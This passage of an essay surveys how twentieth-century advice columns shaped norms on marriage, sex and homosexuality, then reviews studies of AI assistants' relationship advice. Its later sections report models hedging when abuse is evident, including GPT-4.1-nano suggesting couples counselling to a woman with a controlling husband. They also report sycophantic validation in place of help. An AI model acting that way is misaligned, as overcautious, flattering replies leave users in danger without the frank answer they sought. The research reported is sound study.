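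Lockheart told the wives of a gambler, a habitual adulterer and a constant critic to stop arguing and keep their dignity. She recommended flattery when she thought a husband could be improved. She wrote that men were "90 per cent vanity", so she suggested that a young wife who missed being courted could admire the way her husband carved the joint and buy him a flashy bow tie now and then. Brewer objects that this advice took the husband's greater power for granted. The gambler's wife would still have no money of her own, even if she kept her self-respect.

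The norm against divorce already had exceptions in this magazine, most clearly for violence. Brewer sums up the message as a demand that women "either conquer or endure their hardships", but Lockheart told a young wife whose husband bullied and beat her to see a lawyer or call the police, and to do something soon. In January 1950 another of the magazine's columnists, "Paterfamilias", wrote that some children of miserable marriages would have been better off if their parents had parted.

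Lockheart allowed no exceptions on housework. A reader called Mary wanted a say in which of her husband's friends came to the house, and a wage for her work as housekeeper and nurse. She had asked Lockheart not to quote her letter, so readers saw only a hostile summary under the mocking heading "A Woman's Rights". Lockheart replied, "When a woman demands 'rights' she forfeits privileges". Another wife, Elizabeth, wrote that her friends criticised her for not making her husband help with the chores. Lockheart praised Elizabeth and called the friends "incompetent drones".

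Elizabeth's friends had evidently stopped believing in the rule that Lockheart was defending. That month the magazine also ran an article by "Penny Wise", who complained that mothers were the only unpaid workers in the country. Lockheart was trying to enforce a norm, but the magazine, and even her own column, included arguments against it.

### Private answers to political problems

Mary's complaint was about more than her own husband. Most wives did the housework without pay, and few could have found a job that paid anything like a man's wage. British socialist feminists of the 1970s and 1980s charged that advice columnists ignored such causes and failed to see that women's problems "may have political origins", as quoted by Loughran. A columnist could tell a wife to talk to her husband, but that would not change the divorce law or what employers paid women.

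The best-known version of the charge that advice columns enforced social norms came from the sociologist Angela McRobbie (1978). She analysed *Jackie*, the most popular British magazine for teenage girls, published by the conservative Dundee firm D.C. Thomson. In its picture stories, a girl had to wait for love to find her and then be faithful, although her boyfriend might fall for any pretty girl he saw. Other girls were rivals, or company for those who had failed to find a boy. McRobbie argued that the problem page existed because these stories made girls anxious. The page dealt with the anxiety one girl at a time, and never suggested that girls might act together to do something about boys' behaviour.

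McRobbie admitted that her analysis would stay "one-sided" until somebody found out how girls actually read the magazine. She has since become a little kinder to the problem page. Her new essay accompanying the reprinted study in *Feminism, Young Women and Cultural Studies* says the personal problems opened "a window into the world of sexuality" when girls often learned nothing about it at school or at home (McRobbie, 2024). This is a concession, since a girl who learns what her parents would not tell her is a little less under their control. But the information was limited. Jackie's "Dear Doctor" column reassured readers about their periods and their weight, and did not mention contraception, masturbation or abortion.

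### The case that columns loosened norms

The strongest claims that advice columns loosened social norms concern newspapers. Langhamer's *Everyday advice on everyday love* summarises Adrian Bingham's history of British newspaper problem pages, which he divides into three periods. In the 1930s and 1940s, columnists staunchly defended conventional morality and treated sex as a dangerous instinct. In the 1950s and 1960s, they printed more challenging letters and wrote more positively about sex, and from 1970 they put entertainment first. Bingham concludes that by the 1960s these pages had helped to change British attitudes. A wife who read every week that other women expected sexual pleasure could begin to think she was entitled to it too.

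Teenage magazines also differed from one another more than McRobbie's study of Jackie suggests. *From ‘marriage bureau’ to ‘points of view’* (Tebbutt, 2017) covers the advice pages of Mirabelle, a rival that ran from 1956 to 1977. Its first columnist, Vivien Ashley, owned a marriage bureau in Manchester and named the page after it. When a 17-year-old wrote that she and her boyfriend were always having rows and he blamed her, Ashley told her to try to be more understanding. About fifteen years later, the columnist "Lesley" told a girl whose boyfriend decided everything they did, and threatened to leave if she complained, to call his bluff because he was "getting away with too much".

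By the mid-1970s Mirabelle's advisers were answering letters about contraception, rape and domestic violence. When one of them, "Evie", left in 1976, she wrote that most letters had at first been about spots or treacherous best friends, but many now came from girls who refused "to accept traditional attitudes". Tebbutt finds that the advice page often contained the strongest feminist message in a teenage magazine. Several columnists in women's magazines, including Anna Raeburn, Virginia Ironside and Irma Kurtz, had taken part in the women's movement or acknowledged its influence.

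Campaigners on the moral right objected to the change. Valerie Riches of the Responsible Society, a group founded in 1971 that opposed teaching children about contraception, wanted such columns suppressed. She called them "anti-parent", though the columnists often told girls to respect their parents' views. She said that a child writes in a moment of pique, and once her problem is printed "it becomes the problem of a whole generation". McRobbie had made nearly the opposite complaint, that the problem page turned what girls had in common into separate private troubles.

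Riches and McRobbie were each right about part of the process. An answer was addressed to one girl, but thousands of others with the same boyfriend trouble read it and learned they were not alone. Tebbutt's examples do not rebut all of McRobbie's argument. In one, a boyfriend kept joking in public about a girl's flat chest, and the columnist advised her to tell him that she would find someone more sensitive unless he stopped at once. This is much better advice than Ashley's, but the girl still has to deal with him by herself.

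### Who was the authority on love?

A columnist who contradicted a reader's parents was claiming to know better than they did. Langhamer traces this contest for authority in Woman's Own from 1940 to 1960, when social researchers and marriage counsellors were offering expert guidance on love and parents expected a say in whom their children married. Mary Grant ran a feature called "Is Mother Right?", which implied that mothers could be wrong. Grant's predecessor, Leonora Eyles, answered a woman with a drunken husband by blaming the mother who had forced her to marry him.

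Grant also conceded authority to the letter-writers. When a reader could not tell which of two young men she loved, Grant replied that real love was so overwhelming that she "wouldn't have to ask anybody's advice". Grant told a woman who had two prosperous suitors and loved neither that nobody could build a happy marriage on money alone. Earlier generations had encouraged working-class girls in particular to choose a husband more practically. Grant was helping to replace that norm with another, that people should marry only for love.

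The new norm that people should marry for love made the old rule against affairs harder to defend, because a wife who loved another man could give the same reason for leaving. Letters making this argument arrived almost every week, and the agony aunts always rejected it. One woman had been apart from her husband for five years and was in love with a married man, whom her little girl adored. Grant told her to end the relationship at once, because "we cannot just take what we want".

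Some readers argued with the columnist in print. During the war a wife protested at Eyles's habit of telling women to forgive unfaithful husbands, and said she hated the other girl "even more than I hate Hitler". Eyles replied that men "are not made like women" and could have an affair while still loving their wives. Her answer loosened one norm by excusing the husband and enforced another by making forgiveness the wife's job. Eyles could also be lenient to wives, and advised one who had borne another man's child while her husband was in the army to keep it secret for good. In both cases she advised the course most likely to keep the marriage going.

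### Thirty years of Woman's Own

Loughran's study follows the same problem page from 1960 to 1990. She read four issues a year, one each from January, April, July and October, which gave her more than 900 letters and answers. The page's writers hardly changed, so a change in the advice probably did not come from a new columnist's temperament. A sample this small could miss a controversy that lasted a month, but not a lasting shift. Loughran quotes typical exchanges and does not count how often each kind of advice appeared, so her article is better evidence of the direction of change than of its speed.

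In the early 1960s, letters about sex before marriage nearly always involved an unplanned pregnancy, which made them a warning to everyone else. Ten years later, Grant treated sex before marriage as a fairly normal part of courtship. The basis for her advice had also changed. In 1969 a 17-year-old told her that even slight petting was wrong before marriage. Grant supported the girl's decision but said such things depended more on a couple's own feelings and standards than on rules about right and wrong. In 1973 a woman in her early twenties wrote that she had pains after long sessions of petting. Grant said she could marry, have sex using birth control or end the relationship, and left the choice to her.

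In the same issue, a woman of 50 who was looking after her elderly parents asked whether it was safe to start a sexual relationship two years after her last period. Grant told her to "go ahead". A few months later she printed a letter from a reader shocked by this advice. By 1977 Grant was also reassuring readers that it was all right to be a virgin, evidently because young people were under a new pressure to have sex.

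Loughran describes the change as a move from external moral standards to the letter-writer's own judgement. Her clearest example is from 1981, when Angela Willans told a young woman to end her affair with a married man. Willans wrote that the affair was wrong "not because anyone else says so", but because the woman's guilt showed that it broke her own standards. Willans used this new argument to reach a traditional conclusion. The woman presumably also felt love, but Willans did not treat that as a sign of what her standards were. A columnist who decides which feelings reveal a letter-writer's true values still has considerable power over the conclusion.

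Columnists also continued to insist on responsibility. In 1977 a woman of 27, who had enjoyed "a lot of sex games" with a former boyfriend, worried that she was becoming promiscuous. Grant did not criticise the games, but told her, "if you don't want a promiscuous life, don't lead one". The next year a 17-year-old wanted to go on the pill in case she had sex without meaning to. Grant asked whether it might be better to avoid situations in which she could not make a rational choice. Grant did not condemn sex outside marriage in either reply, but treated both readers as able to control their behaviour.

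The ideal of the stable couple was the other constant. Advisers approved of sexual pleasure because they thought it held couples together. When a woman in 1987 was living with a kind but boring man and having an affair with an exciting, unreliable one, Willans offered her a reading list to help her find the excitement at home. By the end of the decade, Loughran finds, columnists had extended the ideal to gay couples, holding that their relationships were as valid as straight ones if they followed the same loving, stable model.

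Loughran attributes the changes to practical circumstances. In the early 1960s, contraception was unreliable, abortion was illegal and few women could support a child alone, so a rule against sex outside marriage protected women from these dangers. When the circumstances changed, columnists adjusted the rule. On this account, columnists followed doctors and Parliament more than they led them, although Marjorie Proops and several others had campaigned for abortion reform before it passed.

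### The critics of therapeutic culture

Loughran uses the letters to test a much larger argument about what psychology has done to morals. Therapeutic culture is the spread of psychological language and ideas from the clinic into everyday life, and its critics disagree about the damage:

- **Philip Rieff** argued in 1966 that people had stopped asking what their faith or community demanded of them and had made their own well-being the goal of life.
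- **Christopher Lasch** argued in 1979 that Americans had become absorbed in themselves, depended on experts and found lasting commitments hard to keep.
- **Frank Furedi** argued in 2004 that people had learned to think of themselves as fragile and in need of professional support.
- **Nikolas Rose** argued in 1989 that psychology had not freed people from control, but had taught them to watch, judge and manage themselves.

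Woman's Own gives Rieff and Lasch little support, even though an advice column seems a likely place to find what they describe. Grant and Willans never told anyone to pursue happiness at a family's expense, and they treated selfishness as a sign of immaturity. The column also gives Furedi little support. In 1964 Grant told a woman in love with the wrong man, "you are not powerless", and Willans was still saying much the same in 1989.

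Rose's argument is harder to dismiss, even though Loughran finds little of the self-examination that Rose describes. Columnists usually preferred a leaflet or a frank talk to a search for hidden motives. But a woman who has to consult her own guilt to find out whether her affair is wrong no longer needs a vicar to reprimand her. She is supervising herself in something like the way Rose had in mind.

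These findings come from one British weekly, whereas Lasch was writing about the United States and Furedi mostly about the years after Loughran's sample ends. One could also object that Woman's Own was old-fashioned and that the racier tabloids were a better guide to how the culture was changing. But Loughran has shown that one of the most widely read problem pages in Britain combined psychological language with a strict sense of duty for thirty years, whereas the critics had tended to assume that one would drive out the other.

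### Immigrants, Black Americans and Italians

Most histories of the advice column concern white, English-speaking readers, and some general claims about the form look weaker for other readers. A Bintel Brief appeared in the Forward, a socialist newspaper whose editors did not consider jobs and wages private matters. Isaac Metzker's 1971 anthology of the column includes a 1907 letter from a 17-year-old factory worker in New Jersey who had lost her job after refusing a married foreman's advances. The editors told her to make the whole story public, so that the town would force him out and she could get her job back.

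Three years later a wife asked the Forward whether she had the right to go to evening school twice a week. Her husband objected, and when she came home he deliberately left her standing outside the door. The editors said she had every right to go and scolded him for wanting to keep her enslaved. These answers count against McRobbie's view that a problem page by its nature treats problems as individual ones. A columnist could tell readers to act in public if the newspaper's owners and editors believed in public action, but D.C. Thomson, which kept unions out of its firm, did not.

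Ebony, a monthly magazine for Black Americans, had an even more political columnist, Martin Luther King Jr. He wrote "Advice for Living" in 1957 and 1958, soon after leading the Montgomery bus boycott. He answered questions about public affairs as well as love, and told one reader that nuclear weapons should be banned. But when a woman complained that her husband was having an affair, King asked only her to change. He suggested, as Lou Lockheart might have, that she study the other woman and ask herself whether she nagged or neglected her grooming.

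Divorce law was far stricter in Italy than in Britain or the United States, with no divorce allowed until 1970. Brewer cites Penny Morris's study of Italian advice columns in the 1950s, which found that women increasingly expected marriage to make them happy and not just respectable. A change in the divorce law cannot have caused this, because the law stayed the same for more than a decade afterward. The letters are evidence that a norm was weakening among ordinary women well before politicians acted, but not that the columnists had weakened it.

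### Homosexuality in Ann Landers and Dear Abby

In January 1958 a boy wrote to King that he felt about boys the way he ought to feel about girls. King replied kindly that the problem was not uncommon and that the feeling was probably "culturally acquired". He advised the boy to see a good psychiatrist. This was close to standard medical opinion. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and most psychiatrists who wrote about it thought treatment might help.

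Phillips, who wrote Dear Abby, did not accept this. When readers attacked her for refusing to condemn homosexuals, she replied in 1971 that gay people's sexuality was "as natural and normal for them as ours is for us". *Dear Abby*, Marcus's podcast interview with Phillips and notes on her work, reproduces her most famous reply, from 3 May 1972. A reader signing as "Up in Arms" complained that two men, one about 50 and the other about 24, had moved in across the street, and that their visitors included men who looked like women, people of several races and two nuns. When the reader asked how to improve the neighbourhood, Phillips answered, "You could move."

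Dear Abby told readers that homosexuality was not an illness, but her sister, Ann Landers, disagreed. On 9 January 1973 Landers called it unnatural and, "in spite of what some psychiatrists say, a sickness". University of Minnesota Libraries' *Dear Abby and Dear Ann helped form attitudes on GLBT issues* (2013) quotes the column. Landers also wrote in it that she had pleaded for compassion and equal rights for homosexuals for 18 years and would continue to do so. She probably saw no contradiction, since sick people also deserve kindness and rights, but a gay teenager would still have learned from her column that he was ill.

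For some readers, advice columns were a large part of what the local newspaper printed about gay issues. Robert Halfhill, a Minneapolis man, saved press reports on the subject. His collection contains 12 clippings from the Minneapolis Tribune for 1973, six of them Ann Landers columns, and 54 for 1974, 10 of them hers. One man's clippings are an imperfect record, but he was looking for this material and had no obvious reason to prefer Landers to the news pages.

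Landers was right that psychiatrists disagreed. In December 1973, eleven months after her column, the American Psychiatric Association's board voted to stop classing homosexuality as a mental disorder, and 58% of the members who voted in a ballot the next year upheld the decision. Phillips had reached the same view at least two years earlier, and she credited Franz Alexander, a family friend who directed the Chicago Institute for Psychoanalysis. He had told her in about 1945 that homosexuality had no cure because it was not a disease. She was recalling this more than forty years later and may have made the story neater than it was. If she remembered correctly, she took a minority view from an expert and printed it for millions of people before most experts accepted it.

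The general public took much longer. In 1973 about seven in ten Americans told the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, that sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong, and the figure was no lower in the late 1980s. Phillips regularly received hate mail, much of it quoting the Bible. She said many newspapers complained but, as far as she knew, none dropped her over it. Landers could therefore probably have printed a more accepting answer in 1973 and kept her column, and she wrote the answer she did because she believed it.

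Landers later came to accept homosexuality. In 1992 she asked gay readers whether they were glad to be gay, and most of those who replied said yes. By 1984 Phillips had moved from giving opinions to sending readers to an organisation. That year she referred the distraught parent of a gay child to PFLAG, a group for the families of gay people that also campaigned for gay rights. PFLAG credits her column with helping to bring it national attention. In 2007 Phillips's daughter Jeanne, by then writing as Abby, publicly supported same-sex marriage. Gallup found that 46% of Americans supported it that year, and first recorded a majority in 2011.

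On this issue, Phillips was ahead of most of her readers. Landers was ahead of many of hers on equal rights, but behind the psychiatrists who were about to win the argument. Both sisters were following gay activists, who had taken greater risks. The activists had been demonstrating for years before Phillips wrote "You could move", and had disrupted psychiatrists' meetings to demand the change that the board made in 1973. A columnist with a safe job could repeat the activists' case to people who would never have listened to it from them.

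### Why the printed letters cannot settle the matter

In 1971 Phillips wrote that homosexuality was natural, but the survey figures had not improved by the late 1980s. If her column changed minds, it did so slowly, or it changed too few for a national poll to detect, or other people became less accepting at the same time. It may have mattered most to gay readers, who already believed that sex between men was permissible but may have needed to hear it from somebody respectable.

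For most other norms the evidence is poorer, because historians have only the letters that editors chose to print. A magazine might, for example, receive 1,000 letters a month in both 1960 and 1975, of which 100 mention sex before marriage. If the editor prints none of those 100 in 1960 and ten in 1975, a historian who reads both years' issues will conclude that readers' lives changed greatly, even though only the editor's choices did. A historian could also miss a real change if the letters changed a great deal but a nervous editor kept printing the same kinds as before.

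Even a complete set of readers' letters would not show whether columnists influenced readers or the reverse. Tebbutt points out that franker answers encouraged franker letters, which made still franker answers possible, so columnists and readers may have influenced each other. The pill, easier divorce and women's wages were also changing both groups. Evie at Mirabelle could have received so many letters from defiant girls because of what Lesley had told their older sisters, or because the girls had watched the same television programmes and expected to earn their own living.

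Printed disagreement is no more reliable as evidence of what readers thought. Lovegrove (2019), in *Interactions in the text*, a study of British girls' magazines from 1955 to 2000, opens with a blonde reader's 1995 complaint, printed in *Mizz*, about an article claiming that boys preferred dark hair. Lovegrove argues that girls did challenge what they read, but that publishing their objections also helped the magazine, because it kept readers involved and could soothe parents and advertisers when an article had gone too far. Grant's decision to print the objection from the reader who was shocked by her advice to the 50-year-old may have served the same purpose.

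Better evidence would have to come from outside the printed columns. Where the unprinted letters survive, historians can compare them with the letters the editor chose to print. American syndication may also have created a rough experiment, because exclusive territories left some towns with only one sister's column. In 1973 people in a Landers town read that homosexuality was a sickness, while people in an Abby town had read that it was natural. If attitudes in the two kinds of town diverged over the following years, the columns would be a plausible cause, provided the towns had been similar beforehand and their editors had not picked the sister who already agreed with their readers.

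## Whose norms do AI assistants pass on?

Researchers can give AI assistants the same problem many times, word for word, and count the answers, which they can't do with past columnists such as Ann Landers and Dear Abby. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared several models' advice with what people said in response to 11,565 posts on Reddit's r/relationship_advice. The models described bad behaviour in much the same terms as the forum, but were far less likely to tell people to leave.

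### A forum and four models

The posts date from October 2025 to January 2026. Van Nuenen took the top-voted comment of at least 200 characters as the human answer to each one. He then gave the text of each post, without its title or any instructions, to four models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek v3.2 and Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral.

He compared the answers by counting terms from two lists. The "leave" list includes "divorce", "break up", "walk away" and "run", and the "stay" list includes "work on", "communicate", "compromise" and "couples therapy". The leave ratio is the number of leave terms divided by the total from both lists, so an answer with three leave terms and one stay term scores 0.75.

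| Measure | Reddit | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT-4.1-nano | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave ratio, all posts | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Leave ratio, 153 posts where commenters largely agreed on leaving | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Therapy words per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) | 2.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| Phrases permitting action, for each phrase of validation | 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

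In the 153 posts, at least 70% of the comments leaned towards leaving. Most of the posts described abuse, infidelity or a threat to someone's safety. The average gap between the models and the forum grew from 0.28 to 0.41 on the 153 posts. It should have been smallest there if the models held back only when a situation was unclear.

The models did respond to the more serious cases. Their scores rose by about half, roughly the same proportion as the forum's, but from a much lower starting point. These figures don't fully support Van Nuenen's conclusion that the models have a ceiling on how directive they will be, however clear the case. He also chose these posts because the comments were full of words about leaving, which was bound to raise the forum's score.

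Another of his tests is harder to explain away. He had the same models sort every post by topic, and in 891 cases all four chose a category that implied harm. The leave ratio for these posts was 0.64 in the top comments and 0.39 in the models' advice. For posts that no model had put in such a category, the models' ratio was 0.28. Sorting and advising were separate requests, so the models gave advice without access to their own labels. Still, their advice differed only modestly between the two groups of posts.

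### What the models said instead

One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and had begun timing her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling behaviour, told her "You are allowed to have friends", and advised her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano responded that it was understandable to feel "frustrated and constrained", and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. Domestic violence organisations advise against couples counselling when a partner is abusive.

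Van Nuenen sorts such phrases into four levels: outright permission ("you can leave"), conditional permission ("if he doesn't change, consider leaving"), affirmation of a principle ("you deserve better") and sympathy ("that sounds really hard"). Forum users wrote about five permission phrases, outright or conditional, for every phrase of affirmation or sympathy. The models produced about one for every four.

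The models also directed attention to the absent partner. Ministral used phrases such as "understand his perspective" 32 times as often as the forum, and GPT-4.1-nano used them 10 times as often. This advice is sensible for a couple who bicker about chores, but a woman whose husband times her shopping has probably already thought a good deal about his perspective. Columnists who told wives to endure bad husbands gave such women much the same advice in harsher words.

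The models used therapeutic words such as "boundaries", "healing" and "self-worth" at a fairly steady rate whatever the problem was, while Reddit commenters used them heavily on some topics and hardly at all on others. When someone asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more, the top comment proposed dividing it in proportion to income. A model advised honouring "your own boundaries around financial security". The critics of therapeutic culture would find more support in the models' answers than in Woman's Own.

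### Problems with the comparison

r/relationship_advice, where strangers vote on advice, is a strange standard for judging anyone. The voters reward certainty, hear one side of the story and don't live with the consequences of a divorce. Van Nuenen chose the forum because its norms are extreme and therefore easy to measure, and he does not recommend that assistants copy it. He also found that commenters agreed most readily when a post fitted a familiar story. Controlling behaviour was the subject of 8% of all posts but 28% of those with strong agreement, while family conflicts and cultural differences rarely produced agreement.

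Counting words is crude, since "don't leave him over this" scores the same as "leave him". As a check, two people compared 50 pairs of answers. They judged the human answer more inclined towards leaving in 76% of pairs and the model's answer more therapeutic in 96%. The word counts are therefore fairly reliable for the direction of the differences, but not for their exact size.

The four models were also small or cheap, and the leading assistants may behave differently. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 1,280 situations from Reddit. They used another model to sort the replies into five approaches, according to how comforting or challenging each reply was and whether it helped the person see the situation realistically and make a choice. Between 91.3% and 99.8% of the models'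 replies were comforting and supportive, compared with 46.2% of the human ones. Using a different model to sort the replies changed the size of the gap but not its direction. Stronger models are evidently just as uniform in tone. But a comforting reply can still tell a woman to leave, so the result does not show that the stronger models share the smaller ones' reluctance.

Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, give a reason to expect some improvement. To find replies in which warmth had replaced help, raters judged whether each reply would still be a useful answer without its purely supportive sentences. In scenarios designed to elicit empty comfort, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 37.7% across 18 models, and models that users rate more highly generally did better. But a reply full of practical tips for a calm conversation would pass this test even if the woman needed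 to hear that she could leave.

### How an assistant can agree with someone and still hold back

Assistants flatter people who ask about their quarrels, as the ELEPHANT benchmark showed, but they often don't tell an unhappy wife that she is right to leave. Goffman's idea of "face" explains why. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to be free from imposition. Cheng and colleagues count excessive protection of either as sycophancy. "Your feelings are completely valid" protects positive face, and "only you can decide" protects negative face. "Leave him" imposes on her even if she agrees with everything said about her husband, and it may also imply that she was foolish to stay so long. An assistant that has learned to avoid giving offence will therefore tend to sympathise without telling her what to do.

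*ELEPHANT* measures both habits, and they can fail a user in different ways. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of romantic relationship advice, notes that a model may avoid correcting a plainly mistaken user if it puts the user's autonomy first. The same restraint leaves the woman with the controlling husband without an answer, even though she isn't mistaken about anything.

It also helps to separate a user's feelings from her account of events and from what she proposes to do. An assistant can tell Nell that finding £3,000 missing must have been a shock without agreeing that only Owen was at fault or telling her to move out. Some measures of sycophancy don't make these distinctions. *FIGS* found that *ELEPHANT*'s test for validation flagged any acknowledgement of feelings, including one that opened a correct and independent reply. A high validation score is therefore weak evidence that a model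 has taken the user's side.

Ariel and Laban found that flattery and unhelpfulness can also occur separately. In one set of complicated but low-pressure scenarios, 35% of replies were sycophantic, but warmth displaced practical help in only 7.5%. For example, a model can praise a bad plan and still list the steps for carrying it out.

A model may harm a couple most when it endorses one partner's complaint but gives little guidance. In van Nuenen's sample, the models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flag" about as often as people on the forum did. A user who reads that her partner is manipulative, and then that she might consider an open conversation, may come away angrier with him and no clearer about what to do.

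OpenAI's rule against deciding for users whether to leave a partner makes sense for an unhappy but safe relationship, because the user knows far more about it and has to live with the outcome. But telling a wife "you are allowed to have friends" doesn't make that decision for her. It tells her that her husband has no right to forbid this, and leaves her to decide what to do. An assistant could say such things without breaking OpenAI's rule, and the forum's answers were often better because they included them.

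### Where the caution comes from

Van Nuenen suspects safety training, but he could not separate its effect from that of the training text or the general style that companies want in an assistant. He also tested whether the models could write like the forum, by prompting them to answer 500 posts as a commenter there would. This cut the gap in recommendations to leave by 38% (one DeepSeek answer read "DUMP HER") and the gap in hedging by 48%. On the balance between permission and validation, however, the models' answers moved further from the forum's.

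The reluctance may extend beyond relationships. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which models consistently favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes".

Kumar and colleagues could examine training more directly because the developers of a small model called Olmo-3-7B have released versions from successive stages. Before tuning, 26.9% of its replies to people seeking advice were comforting. After it was trained to imitate example answers, the share was 70.2%. Further training on which of two answers was better raised the share to 78.2%, and in the finished model it was 74.0%. Most of the change therefore came from the examples, before any comparison of answers could reward flattery, so for this model at least, whoever chose the examples influenced its manner more than whoever judged its answers.

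Training on Reddit's own advice did not fix this. When Kumar and colleagues taught the model to imitate human replies, its replies became as varied as people's, but they were often nasty. Where the human had challenged someone constructively, 57% to 68% of the imitations were harsh and offered no way forward. In a blind comparison, 178 people with experience of giving advice preferred the imitations to the original model's replies only about a quarter of the time.

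A gentler method worked better. The researchers used each human reply as a guide to whether the situation called for comfort, challenge or practical help, and let the model write the words. They then rewarded the model for quality. A second group of 159 raters expected this version to help people more in the long run than the original, but also thought it more likely to do harm.

### Advice across countries and languages

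Assistants' advice seems cautious compared with Reddit's, but it can seem bold compared with public opinion elsewhere. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users in ten countries. Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (family and community first) to 5 (the individual first). The study compared these scores with the World Values Survey, which records people's beliefs in many countries.

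On average, the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and for questions about arranged marriage and a wife's career, where the advice included lines like "you are not obligated to stay". Advice about challenging a manager was slightly more deferential than the survey answers. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist overall than the survey answers, apparently because the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese people now report being.

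The size of these gaps means little, because a score for advice about one unhappy marriage doesn't measure the same thing as a country's average opinion of divorce. A Nigerian wife may also be asking an assistant because she disagrees with her neighbours, much as the Forward's readers wrote in about husbands who wanted to keep them at home. The pattern is more informative, because the gap was widest where people put family first most strongly. This suggests that the advice varied less between countries than opinion does.

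Researchers who want to know what a model would tell a Korean speaker often ask it, as a shortcut, to answer in English as a native Korean speaker. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) tested whether this works. The study took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum and translated them into 12 other languages. Eight models answered each question in each of those languages, and also in English while playing a native speaker of that language. In a separate task, each model chose one of three responses to the problem: confrontation (raising it directly with the other person or someone in authority), redirection (taking a less direct route, such as mediation or compromise) or disengagement (pulling back).

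| How the model received the question | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| In English, as a "native speaker" of another language | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| In the other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

Using another language changed how often the models chose confrontation about three times as much as assigning a persona did. For Japanese, Korean and Chinese, the models chose confrontation 23% of the time when using the language and 28% when assigned a persona. The gap between the two methods varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation in 19.3% of cases when using the other language and 30.4% when assigned a persona, while the two figures for one of Google's Gemma models were within a percentage point of each other.

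The open-ended answers differed too. In one case, a user complained that her boyfriend always responded to criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested she present the criticism as a way to improve the relationship. When it wrote in English as a Korean "native speaker", it suggested she demand that he take responsibility. In general, the persona answers used more friendly words but gave less help with planning what to do.

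Most of the change came from the language of the question. Poor translation does not seem to have caused it. When Won and Hu translated the questions into another language and back into English, the models chose confrontation 35.4% of the time, close to the original figure. When the models read the question in the other language but had instructions to answer in English, they chose it 30.1% of the time. A Korean woman in Toronto might get different advice about her mother-in-law depending on which language she types in.

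None of this shows that the Korean answers are right for Koreans, because Won and Hu did not ask native speakers to judge them and the problems came from an English-language forum. A team that tests its model's advice in English, using personas, will not see the advice that most users in Seoul receive. The team also cannot apply a standard correction, because Jeripity Venkata found that, for users who had named their country, writing in the local language made Claude's advice more family-minded and Gemini's more individualist, with no clear effect on GPT-5.4's.

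### Do different assistants give the same advice?

Readers who disliked Ann Landers's views on homosexuality could turn to Dear Abby, if a newspaper in their town carried it. Users of AI assistants have a similar choice only if the assistants give different advice. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, asked seven models who was to blame in 10,826 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. Reddit users had found the writer not to blame in 76.4% of the posts. GPT-4 did so in 75%, Claude Haiku in 86.9% and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 in 1%.

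The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for systematic disagreement. Between pairs of models it ranged from −0.64 to 0.33. The models were more consistent with themselves when they judged the same post again, with alphas as high as 0.89 for Claude Haiku. In one post, the writer had refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her anxious 18-year-old sister. Reddit users blamed the writer, GPT-4 blamed nobody, Claude Haiku cleared the writer, and Google's Gemma blamed both sisters.

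These models are old, and some of their disagreement has little to do with morality. Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79% of posts, which probably reflects a bias toward one label more than moral judgment. But even the three models that behaved most alike, GPT-4, Claude Haiku and Google's PaLM 2, agreed only weakly. Pooling the models worked better than relying on most of them individually. When more models gave the same verdict, more Reddit users tended to have given it too.

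Other researchers emphasise how similar models' answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and compared the meaning and wording of the answers. The average similarity between different models' answers was between 71% and 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, models from many companies kept producing "time is a river".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will look alike. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% of pairs still passed the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used for strong similarity. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. But nobody had measured how alike people's answers would be, and changing the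 prompt made the models' answers more varied. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that models can agree "too much" only relative to some expected level, which researchers have to choose.

Studies of the advice AI assistants give suggest that someone who switches assistants may get a different opinion about who was wrong, but in much the same tone. The four models in Van Nuenen's study all put a post in the same category only 17.8% of the time, and DeepSeek's leave ratio was twice Ministral's. Yet every model advised leaving less than the forum did and used more therapeutic language. Kumar and colleagues tested three leading models from rival companies, and nearly all took the same comforting approach.

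In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues used 1,618 real dilemmas and found that models reproduce human moral judgements only when people largely agree. Van Nuenen's models, by contrast, were furthest from the forum when its members agreed. Both findings can be true because judging behaviour and recommending action are different tasks, and a model can share the forum's view that a husband is behaving badly and still suggest counselling.

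### The risk of a shared blind spot

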